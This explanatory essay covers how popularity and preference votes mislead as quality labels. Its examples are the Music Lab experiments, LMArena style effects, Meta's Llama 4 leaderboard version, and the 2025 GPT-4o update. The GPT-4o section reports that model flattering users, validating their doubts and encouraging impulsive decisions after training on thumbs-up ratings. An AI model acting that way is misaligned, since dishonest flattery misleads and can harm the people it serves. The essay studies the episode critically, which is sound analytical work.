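Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds," each with its own download counts, which started at zero.

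The same song could do well in one of the eight worlds and poorly in another. The rankings should have been similar if downloads depended only on the songs and people's existing tastes. The most popular songs also took a larger share of downloads when people could see the counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, though people may also start at the top of any list.

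The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. "Best" here means most downloaded by people who couldn't see the download counts, so it describes the average taste of a mostly teenage audience.

#### What this means for upvotes and downloads

Developers often use popularity as an easy-to-get label for quality. *LitBench*, for example, compared pairs of stories using Reddit upvotes and required a clear gap between the two. Requiring a gap helps with random noise but not with social influence, which can create large gaps by itself.

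As an extreme example, suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. In the long run, every possible split of downloads is equally likely. Half the time, one song will end up with at least three-quarters of the downloads and would look like a clear winner in a dataset. Real listeners also respond to the music, so they wouldn't follow the crowd this closely.

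Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the songs' popularity rankings and showed the false rankings to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Upvotes should therefore be good enough for separating excellent stories from terrible ones, but much less reliable for choosing between two decent ones. As a reward model improves, it mainly needs better labels for pairs of decent stories. A developer could get these labels by asking new readers to compare the stories without showing them vote counts.

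The Music Lab experiment provides little evidence that popularity changed anyone's taste. The paper's results concern downloads, and people may have downloaded popular songs more often because they tried them first. Each person also took part only once.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

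OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on several reward signals at once. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

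Combining rewards can make a model's behavior change suddenly. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. The total reward is

(1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

where w is the weight on users' ratings. With w at 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 points. With w at 0.4, it trails by 0.2 points. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.05 and both replies started out equally likely, the optimal model would go from writing the frank reply about 3,000 times as often to writing the flattering one about 55 times as often. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly modest change in weights could have a large effect.

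In OpenAI's tests before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later described as the wrong call. The company says it will now block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests are positive.

#### Whether users' taste changed

OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). This seems similar to Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which the warmer chatbot's appeal faded.

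But OpenAI's accounts don't include ratings from the same people at different times. The users who complained may have disliked the update from the start, while those in the test may have stayed happy with it. Or people may have enjoyed each compliment until they noticed that the model complimented everything. They would then have learned that the praise meant nothing, without any change in taste.

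OpenAI also had reasons other than users' taste to withdraw the update. It worried about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behavior, and its rules for the model discourage flattery. The company could reasonably have withdrawn the update even if most users had kept liking it.

The case is therefore better evidence about relying too much on one measure than about changing taste. The thumbs ratings may have accurately recorded which replies people liked, but people can like a reply that is dishonest or bad for them. OpenAI also notes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But personalization could make sycophancy worse by giving the most flattery to the people who respond to it best.

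### How leaderboard votes reward style

On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Companies advertise these scores, so they have a strong incentive to raise them.

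In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that started the leaderboard, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS corrected for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone because newer models seemed more expressive.

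A style correction adds a term to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

total gap = (r_A − r_B) + w × (style_A − style_B)

The weight w measures how much a difference in style, such as extra length, helps an answer win. The fit estimates w from many votes in which the styles differed. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a total gap of about 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining gap is 0.11, and we would expect A to win only about 53% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

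The correction still doesn't fully separate style from quality. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and the correction could wrongly treat that as a style effect. The site, now called Arena, similarly acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

For creative work, it's not clear that developers should correct for tone, length and layout. Someone choosing between two poems judges these as part of the poem, so removing their effects would remove some of the taste that a developer wants to measure. The correction makes more sense for factual questions, since someone who asks for the boiling point of water probably shouldn't prefer an answer because it has more headings.

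LMArena voters respond to a chatbot's intelligence as well as its style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, analyzed their votes with a statistical model that allows for different tastes. Improvements in the chatbots' intelligence accounted for 61% of the estimated gain for the average user, and for 71% in coding.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers then discovered that Meta had released a different version to the public.

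Willison quotes LMArena's response that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and changed its rules. It also added the public version of Maverick. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that a user found this version in 32nd place.

The experimental version dropped from second to fifth with the style correction, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. If length and formatting were its main advantages over the public version, it would probably have fallen further. The rest of the difference might come from tone, humor or better answers, but we can't tell which from the rankings.

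#### Luck, selection and real preference

LMArena let some companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it launched Llama 4. Choosing a score this way is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and it favors versions that got lucky as well as versions that people like.

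The researchers secretly submitted the same model twice to see how much luck matters. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the standard error was around 10. If a company submitted 27 identical models with the same margins, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. That could move a model up several places, but it would raise its expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%.

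Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between second and 32nd place. Choosing among versions that differ can matter more. Two different versions of another model that Singh and colleagues submitted scored 38 points apart. Their simulations are harder to use, because the paper gives the benefit as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

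Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on data from the site helps a model. A model won 49.9% of comparisons on a test with similar prompts when 70% of its fine-tuning data came from LMArena, up from 23.5% when none did. It improved little on other tasks.

The votes for experimental Maverick are still evidence about taste. Nobody has shown that they were fake, and visitors seem to have preferred its answers. But using that score to promote a different model was misleading. Meta could have avoided this by releasing the version people had voted for, but users might then have found that a style they enjoyed in one comparison was tiring in daily use. LMArena votes can't show whether that would have happened, because a typical vote reflects one exchange with anonymous models.

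### What the public data leave out

To study how taste changes, researchers need repeated ratings from the same people over months and a record of what they saw in between. None of the field data here provide both. The Music Lab data are public (Salganik, *musiclab*), but each participant appears only once. Anderson and colleagues followed users for a year without asking what they liked, and OpenAI has not published the results of its user test. The studies of chatbots and electronic music did ask the same people repeatedly, but they were experiments and ended within a few months.

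Some newer data come from more ordinary use. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard based on votes from people who are occasionally asked to compare answers while using a chatbot, instead of visiting a website to vote. But the prompts and models keep changing, so if a person votes differently in March than in January, the cause could be a change in their taste or just in the answers.

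A better design would keep a fixed set of paired outputs, such as jokes in an old and a new style, and ask the same users to compare them blind every month. Some pairs should be new to each user, because people may remember a joke they have already rated. The company would also need to record how often each person had seen each style.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60–40 to 54–46, a company would need about 1,100 people per round if different people answered each time, and usually fewer if the same people did. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit that many.

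Companies may already have some of the comparison groups they need. Spotify kept some users out of its home-page experiments for long periods, and Holtz and colleagues excluded these users from their analysis. Comparing them with everyone else would show how years of recommendations affect listening. To learn how recommendations affect taste, Spotify would also have to ask both groups what they liked.
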